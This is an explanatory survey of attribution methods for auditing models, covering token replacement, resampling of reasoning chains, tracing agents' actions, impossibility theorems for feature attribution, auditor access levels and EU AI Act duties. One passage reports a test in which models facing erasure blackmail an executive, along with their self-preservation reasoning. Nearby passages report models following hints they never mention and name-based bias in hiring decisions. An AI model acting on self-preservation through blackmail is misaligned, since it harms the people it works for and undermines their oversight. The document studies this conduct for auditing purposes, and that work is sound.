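Removing whole sentences can't show which word mattered. For single tokens, Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use RoBERTa, an older language model trained to fill in blanks. ReAGent starts with random scores for all tokens. In each round, it selects 30 percent of the tokens at random, replaces them with RoBERTa's predictions and measures the fall, Δp, in the probability of the next token under study. It then adds

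log[(1 + Δp)/(1 − Δp)]

to the score of every replaced token and subtracts the same amount from the score of every other token. If the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the replaced tokens gain 1.39 and the others lose 1.39. Because the selection varies, a token that matters gains more often than it loses. The rounds stop once the lowest-ranked 70 percent of tokens can be replaced with the original next token still among the model's top three predictions. A final step turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

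In one test prompt, a traveller arrives in Tennessee and later mentions staying in a favourite city, which the model predicts is Nashville. ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city" and, unlike integrated gradients, low scores to an irrelevant sentence in between. Zhao and Shan compared eight methods on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, all small and outdated by today's standards. When they averaged the scores by task and by model, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons.

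The ReAGent paper's comparison of replacements raises doubts about how much RoBERTa contributes to the method's results. With random words from the vocabulary instead of RoBERTa's predictions, ReAGent scored higher on comprehensiveness for all six models. RoBERTa's main benefit was speed. The search took an average of 108 to 364 rounds with its predictions and more than 3,000 with random words. The longer searches may have improved the scores, so the experiment doesn't show which replacement is better. The scoring doesn't favour natural text either, because it sets random entries of the tokens' vectors to zero.

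A model that predicts missing words well can also restore what the analyst meant to remove, which is the text form of replacement leakage. In the invented prompt "She is allergic to penicillin, so instead of amoxicillin the doctor prescribed", if ReAGent selects "penicillin" for replacement, RoBERTa can predict it from "amoxicillin" and put it back. Δp is then zero, so no score changes in that round and "penicillin" gets no credit, even if the model depends on it. ReAGent's printed formula gives RoBERTa the whole text, and no step checks that the new token differs from the old one.

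Forbidding the original word doesn't fully solve this, because RoBERTa could still fill in "antibiotics". A replacement that really changes the meaning, such as "latex", gives the patient a different allergy, and the model may respond to the new allergy as well as to the loss of the old one. An auditor should at least record how often the replacement repeats or paraphrases the original, and rerun the test for important words with several replacements that clearly differ from the original.

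### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each sentence becomes input for the next. Deleting a sentence leaves in place any later sentences that refer to it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the model regenerate everything after the removed sentence.

For each sentence, they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else in its place. If the new sentence means nearly the same as the old one, they discard that continuation. They then compare the final answers:

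importance = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original)

If the right answer appears in 90 percent of continuations with the sentence and 40 percent without it, the sentence's importance is 0.75. The replacement is text the model would write at that point, so it always fits the context.

The method takes a lot of computation. A full analysis of a chain of average length, 144 sentences, requires about 14,400 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 chains generated by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, one right and one wrong for each of ten mathematics problems. Sentences containing a plan or doubt about an earlier step had the most influence on the answer, while those containing arithmetic had less.

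The ranking depends on how the experimenter intervenes. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the chain after each sentence and forced an immediate answer, the arithmetic sentences had the largest effect. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) reports a similar result for models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. It hides spans of reasoning, measures the fall in the answer's probability, and reports that chains of calculation are 11 times as common among the critical spans. These results are compatible with the resampling results because a model that must answer at once can't redo a missing calculation, whereas a model that continues writing can. Forcing an answer or hiding spans shows what the answer depends on, while resampling shows where the chain could have gone another way.

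In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, from five digits of four bits each, overlooking a leading zero. Its thirteenth sentence proposes converting the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forcing an immediate answer doesn't detect the rise because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

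The filter for meaning is crude. It counts two sentences as different if their similarity score is below 0.8, the median for all such pairs, so about half of the pairs count as different regardless of what they mean. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than about ten continuations pass the filter.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) applies resampling to Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It defines a step's importance as the change the step makes to the probability of the final answer, estimated from 50 continuations per step. In one reasoning chain, two self-checks look equally important to a reader, but the first left the probability unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models' predictions of importance from the text alone were better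 than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. A readable chain is therefore a poor guide to which steps mattered, just as explanations written by language models can omit what influenced their output.

With 50 continuations before a step and 50 after it, sampling error alone can shift the estimate by 10 percentage points, the smallest effect that Du and colleagues count. Judging each step separately would produce many false alarms in a chain with hundreds of steps, so they look for lasting jumps across the whole chain. By this standard, steps that matter are fairly rare.

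They also found that letting the smallest model think at length raised the share of responses that were likely to be right from the first step onwards, from 24 to 61 percent. They interpret these responses as cases where the model had in effect solved the problem before it began. But every continuation from the first step still contains a full chain of reasoning, so a high likelihood of being right at that step may only mean that the model reliably reasons its way to the answer.

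### When removed reasoning returns

If a sentence is resampled only once, the model may express the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer reappears, and call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They measure the sentence's importance only in continuations where nothing similar reappears.

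In one test, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive plans to erase it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. In reasoning chains from four models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their absence barely changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail mattered more. Under the simpler measure, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

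The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the one for planning. A continuation in which no blackmail plan reappears will rarely end in blackmail, so selecting such continuations partly selects the outcome. This can make plans look important even if the first planning sentence had little effect. The selection doesn't explain why self-preservation scored low, although a model may be motivated by self-preservation without writing it down.

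Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a new sentence, such as one expressing doubt. The table shows how the text near the insertion changed.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Resampled from the model | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

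The models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, but the difference in how often their plans changed was small, especially for blackmail. The final outcomes differed more, with handwritten sentences having effects close to zero and resampled ones eliminating the behaviour in some cases. A test with handwritten edits can therefore make a model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

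Removing a piece of context may also leave its influence behind in text the model has already written. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then deleted the hint and let the model continue from its earlier reasoning. The more of that reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. An analyst who deleted only the hint and kept the whole chain would conclude that the hint hardly mattered.

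The same thing happened with job applications. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a gender and ethnicity. On average across eight résumés, differences in what the model wrote about the candidates accounted for 77.5 percent of the gap between Black women and white men, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight. A test that deletes the name only after the model has written its reasoning would miss most of such an effect.

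### Longer contexts

Removing passages becomes slow when a context contains hundreds of documents, and most work since ContextCite has tried to reduce the number of runs. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds up existing methods, including Shapley values, by searching step by step for the texts that contributed to an answer. *AttnTrace* (2025), which proposes a competing method based on attention weights, reports that TracLLM takes hundreds of seconds per answer. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose each removal, which reduces the number of runs by up to 30 percent without lowering the quality of the attributions.

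The newest work, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), studies how many runs are needed to approximate, for all passages at once, the effect of removing each one alone. Faster calculation doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, which are likely in long contexts built from web searches.

### Tracing an agent's action

A language model that works as an agent takes actions, such as sending an email or running a program, and reads the results before it continues. An auditor may want to know which earlier message or tool result led to an action. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) splits the agent's history into user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories, so that an attribution method can score whole components instead of individual tokens.

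One action can contain several decisions with different causes. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the agent finds the account number in an email.

| Removed from the history | Probability of choosing to pay | Probability of that account number | Probability of the whole action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 99% | 89% |
| The user's request | 5% | 99% | 5% |
| The email | 85% | 0.1% | 0.09% |

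Removing the email lowers the log-probability of the whole action by 7.0, and removing the user's request lowers it by 2.9. Ranking the inputs by these drops would make the email the main cause, although the agent paid because of the request. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) addresses this by making the auditor's question part of the task. An auditor should get the request when asking why the agent paid, and the email when asking where the account number came from.

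The auditor also has to decide what to do with everything that came after the removed component. If the agent copied the account number into its notes, removing the email but keeping the notes changes little. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) shows how strongly such text can influence an agent. Before moving any files, the agents in the study, built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to work out from their history which ones were locked. When the researchers supplied reasoning written for a history with one lock changed, the agents acted on that reasoning even when their own history contradicted it. An attribution that leaves the agent's latest reasoning in place will therefore tend to identify that reasoning as the cause, rather than the message that led to it.

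Rerunning the agent from the point of removal captures these indirect effects. To find errors, *AgentHallu* (2026) replaces a suspect step with a correct one, reruns the rest, and attributes the error to that step if the final answer changes from wrong to right. The agent may behave differently on each run, so an auditor needs many reruns. The auditor also needs a sandbox if the agent's actions have real effects. During a rerun, the agent may recover the removed information by a legitimate route, for example by searching the inbox again and finding a second copy of the bill.

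It is still unclear how well any of these methods works on agents. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) proposes a shared benchmark because researchers can't yet compare methods consistently across different kinds of agent and behaviour. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has the narrower task of tracing which reasoning steps cause later ones. Such links could help an auditor follow an account number from an email through the agent's notes to the payment.

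## What can an auditor establish with such an attribution?

To show that a model used an input, an auditor can treat the attribution as a shortlist of values to test, without having to trust it. The auditor changes each top-ranked value on its own and runs the model again. If the prediction changes, the model used that value, even if the ranking came from a faulty method.

An auditor can try many values without weakening this result, because a fixed model returns the same output for the same record every time, so one reproducible change is enough. By contrast, a medical researcher who tests 20 unrelated outcomes will probably find a "significant" effect by chance. If a language model samples its answers, the auditor needs repeated runs.

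Claims about the size of an effect need more care. An auditor who tries 50 lactate values and reports only the largest change in the model's output has shown that the model can respond that strongly, but not that it usually does. If the claim is about real patients, the values also have to be plausible.

### Two real cases

Bento and colleagues, all but one of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested TimeSHAP there by using it to explain a fraud model. The client's age added an average of 0.09 to the model's fraud score. The bias audit that followed confirmed a disparity in false alarms between age groups but did not establish its cause, and the paper gives no figures for the disparity. The model could produce the same disparity through other features that vary with age, such as the type of transaction.

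A direct test would rerun the model on the histories of older clients who triggered alarms, changing only the age, and count how many alarms disappear. Bento and colleagues report no such test. They also explained only histories that had triggered an alarm, so their averages can't show how age affected the clients the model cleared.

In one reported alarm, the client's history had 47 events and a score of 0.57, and the amount of the latest transaction accounted for 0.21 of that score. The amount was unusually high, and the client's internet address belonged to a cloud hosting provider, which fraud experts considered suspicious. The experts' agreement makes the explanation plausible. To check whether it is also faithful to the model, an auditor could replace the amount with one that is normal for this client and rerun the model.

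Dynamask's use in intensive care leaves a similar gap. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (Martínez-Agüero, Marques and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,158 stays at a hospital in Fuenlabrada, near Madrid. In 605 of them, a laboratory found bacteria resistant to several drugs. The models predict this from up to 14 days of data on treatments, laboratory cultures and other patients on the unit. Dynamask gave high scores to mechanical ventilation and to the number of other patients with resistant bacteria.

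Attention weights and permutation importance highlighted the same two features, and both features fitted the clinical literature and the hospital staff's experience. Permutation importance is the most useful of these checks because it intervenes on the input, scrambling one feature and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. It selected both features in every version the researchers ran. That is good evidence that the models used ventilation in general, but it doesn't test Dynamask's scores for particular days. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues don't report replacing the cells that Dynamask ranked highest.

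They retrained the models on fewer features, and the best AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.84. But they chose those features using permutation importance, not Dynamask. The improvement also shows only that a small set of features is enough to predict resistance, not that the original model relied on that set.

Dynamask's past-only average, used here to replace masked values, may have hidden some of what the model used, because it leaves constant features such as uninterrupted ventilation unchanged. On the day of admission there are no earlier values to average, so the replacement presumably equals the reading for every feature. If so, masking can't show whether the model used anything from that day, even though ventilation in the first days ranked high by attention weight.

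### Showing that a model did not use an input

The Fuenlabrada heat map covers only the features that change over time. The model receives age, gender and six other fixed features separately, and the mask is not applied to them, so their absence from the heat map is not evidence that the model ignored them.

Even a cell that the mask covers can get a low score when the model uses it. This may happen because a duplicate reading preserves the prediction, a learned replacement leaks the hidden value, or the penalty on the mask excludes an input with a modest effect. Running the model on the replacement alone can expose some leaks, and EVAL-X can expose some masks that encode the answer. But passing both checks doesn't establish that the model ignored an input.

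Shapley values and integrated gradients treat duplicate inputs more evenly than masks do, but a zero from either method isn't reliable evidence that the model ignores an input. As with occlusion, a reading that equals a fixed baseline scores zero even if the model responds to it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of failure is very general. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the record and the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model's output is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

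Now suppose an auditor uses only the scores to decide whether the model responds to small changes in lactate. Specificity is the probability of correctly concluding that it doesn't respond, and sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response that exists. Both refer to the worst case among all the models under consideration. If these models are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, then

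specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An auditor who uses lactate's score to infer how the model responds near the patient's actual lactate value does no better than by tossing a coin. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near that value fixed and changes it further away, where some of the baseline values lie, which can give lactate any score.

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

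The theorem concerns what scores can guarantee when the auditor knows little else about the model. It doesn't imply that every Shapley value is misleading, and for a linear model the scores do identify the response. The experiments tested small changes near the current value. An auditor who instead wants to know what happens when an average replaces the reading can find out by running the model once with that replacement.

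The theorem doesn't apply to learned masks, because they are neither complete nor linear. Bilodeau and colleagues note that several mask methods do better than Shapley values in practice, but that nobody has proved when such methods are reliable.

An alternative is to query the model many times. In one example, an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to any of ten pixels where a watermark might appear. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs give the auditor a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a response of more than 1 percent, without false alarms.

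Searching over a single reading takes much less computation. Suppose an auditor varies a patient's lactate over a range of four standard deviations to detect any effect of at least 5 percentage points, and that the risk can't change by more than 50 points per standard deviation. If the effect reaches 5 points at some lactate value, it must be nonzero at every value less than a tenth of a standard deviation away. Testing 22 evenly spaced values, including both ends of the range, will therefore detect the effect, because neighboring values are less than a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

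The number of combinations to test rises quickly when several readings may interact. Using the same 22 values for each reading, two readings give 484 combinations and six give more than 113 million. The limit on steepness is also an assumption unless the auditor can derive it from the model's weights.

A column with few possible values is easier to test. If a hospital records five ethnic categories, four extra runs per patient are enough to test every alternative. If none of these runs changes the prediction for any of 4,600 randomly chosen patients, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that changing this column alone would alter the prediction for fewer than about 1 in 1,500 patients from the same population.

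Changing one field alone may not show that the model uses it. If the record also contains a preferred language, the model might respond to either that or the field being tested, so changing one has no effect while the other stays the same. The auditor also has to change the two fields together, and the report should list the combinations tested. Even then, the result covers only those fields.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

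An auditor can test directly only for faults they already suspect. One hope is that attributions will reveal faults the auditor hasn't thought of, such as a model relying partly on the type of scanner to detect hip fractures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

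The faulty models were trained on images in which one class had an added signal, either a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A model counted as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes made it predict that class more than 85 percent of the time. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10 percent.

They then compared attributions from four gradient-based methods with an ideal attribution that marks only the signal. The table gives the similarity for images with the text tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

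| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal attribution better for the normal model than for the faulty one. An auditor who took the highlighted tag as proof would therefore judge some normal models faulty. Adding and removing the tag would distinguish normal models from faulty ones, since Adebayo and colleagues sorted the models that way.

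When the images contained no tag, the attributions gave little warning that a model would respond to one. For three of the methods, the faulty and normal models' attributions for hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and attributions may also differ between two normal models from different training runs.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants saw SmoothGrad attributions, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals.

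Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 in the control group and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. With a warning, the median with SmoothGrad was still 3. It fell to 2 only with an explanation that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, so the user in effect has to suspect that concept already.

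These results may not carry over to masks on patient records, because the study used images and gradient-based attributions. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings extend to time series. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more hopefully that some explanations may be effective even for unknown signals. It also proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task.

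TimeSHAP's lead about age shows that an attribution can draw attention to a problem, but any discrimination audit would examine age anyway. An auditor shouldn't rely on the attribution to identify every feature to check. For a hospital model, those features could also include the ward, the measuring device, the time of day and whether a doctor ordered a test.

### Showing that reliance has changed

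A difference between two masks supports this claim only if it exceeds the variation between repeated searches on the same model. An auditor can avoid this variation by measuring the effect of one fixed intervention on both models.

In an invented example, an auditor replaces all laboratory values for 1,000 patients with those of other patients, using the same replacements for the old and new models. The predicted risk changes by an average of 6.0 percentage points in the old model and 8.5 in the new one. The difference between these changes has a standard deviation of 12 points across patients, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference of 2.5 points runs from about 1.8 to 3.2. The auditor can report that the new model responds more strongly to this replacement. The auditor should also test a second kind of replacement, because the new model might merely react more strongly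 to mismatched records.

The result doesn't show whether new data or retraining itself caused the difference.

*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a short argument for why faithful rankings can't always be the same across equally good models. When two such models rely on different members of a correlated pair of sensors, a faithful ranking puts a different sensor first for each model. A single ranking for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the pair tied. Reporting a tie is reasonable when describing what such models generally use, but it would be a mistake when comparing two particular models, because it would hide a real difference. The paper includes a template for disclosing unstable rankings to practitioners and regulators.

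### How much access the auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and receive outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs, and white-box access includes the model's weights and gradients. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code and documentation. These levels allow different tests of an attribution.

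| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Change a named input; run occlusion or TimeSHAP | Queries that return the model's score |
| Trace a language model's answer with ContextCite | The probability of that answer in altered contexts |
| Fit a mask with Dynamask or ExtrMask | Gradients |
| Compare two model versions | Queries to both versions and a shared set of records |
| Separate the effect of new data from that of retraining | Training data and code, or several retrained models |

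Fitting a mask by gradient descent therefore takes more than queries, unless the auditor estimates gradients from the model's outputs, which is inefficient. The simplest way is to change each input slightly in turn, which takes 1,489 runs for one gradient on a MIMIC-III record. A search with 1,000 steps would take about 1.5 million runs per patient. CGS-Mask avoids this estimation because it doesn't need gradients.

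*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because queries give concrete evidence of how the system itself would behave. This holds for a claim that the system uses a particular input, as long as the hospital or bank connects the auditor to the version it has deployed.

Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't rule out a failure without further assumptions. This matters most for a claim that a model doesn't use an input, which an auditor with white-box access can sometimes prove without running millions of queries. If every weight that connects the ethnicity column to the network's first layer is zero, no value in that column can affect the output for any patient. The auditor also has to read the code to check that no earlier processing step copies the column into another input.

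White-box access can also provide evidence about whether a model represents information it was not given directly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal representations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against such adaptation than a set of harmless answers. An auditor could look for ethnicity in a hospital model in the same way. If the classifier succeeds, however, it shows only that the information is present, not that it affects the prediction.

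A developer may fear that an auditor will leak the model. Casper and colleagues describe ways to run white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor can write and debug a test on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. A mask search would suit this arrangement, because the auditor needs only the finished mask and the test results. The auditor could also work at the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites.

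An audited party may be able to influence the explanations an auditor obtains. Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit report disclose the auditor's access and methods. For a mask, the report should include who ran the search, the model version, the replacement used for masked inputs, and the penalty weights.

### What the law requires

Existing rules call for audits or explanations but don't prescribe how to attribute a prediction. When Casper and colleagues reviewed these rules in early 2024, New York City already required bias audits of automated hiring tools. Such an audit can compare outcomes between groups without any attribution. Casper and colleagues also cite the US standards institute NIST, which counts an explanation as accurate if it "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". This definition is close to faithfulness, but it doesn't specify a test.

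Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article names masks, Shapley values or any other attribution method.

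The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, have not yet taken effect. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act doesn't prescribe a method, so an organisation has to decide what evidence supports its explanations. If a lender tells an applicant that a missed payment led to a refusal, it is claiming that the model used that missed payment. The lender can check this claim by removing the missed payment from the record and running the model again.
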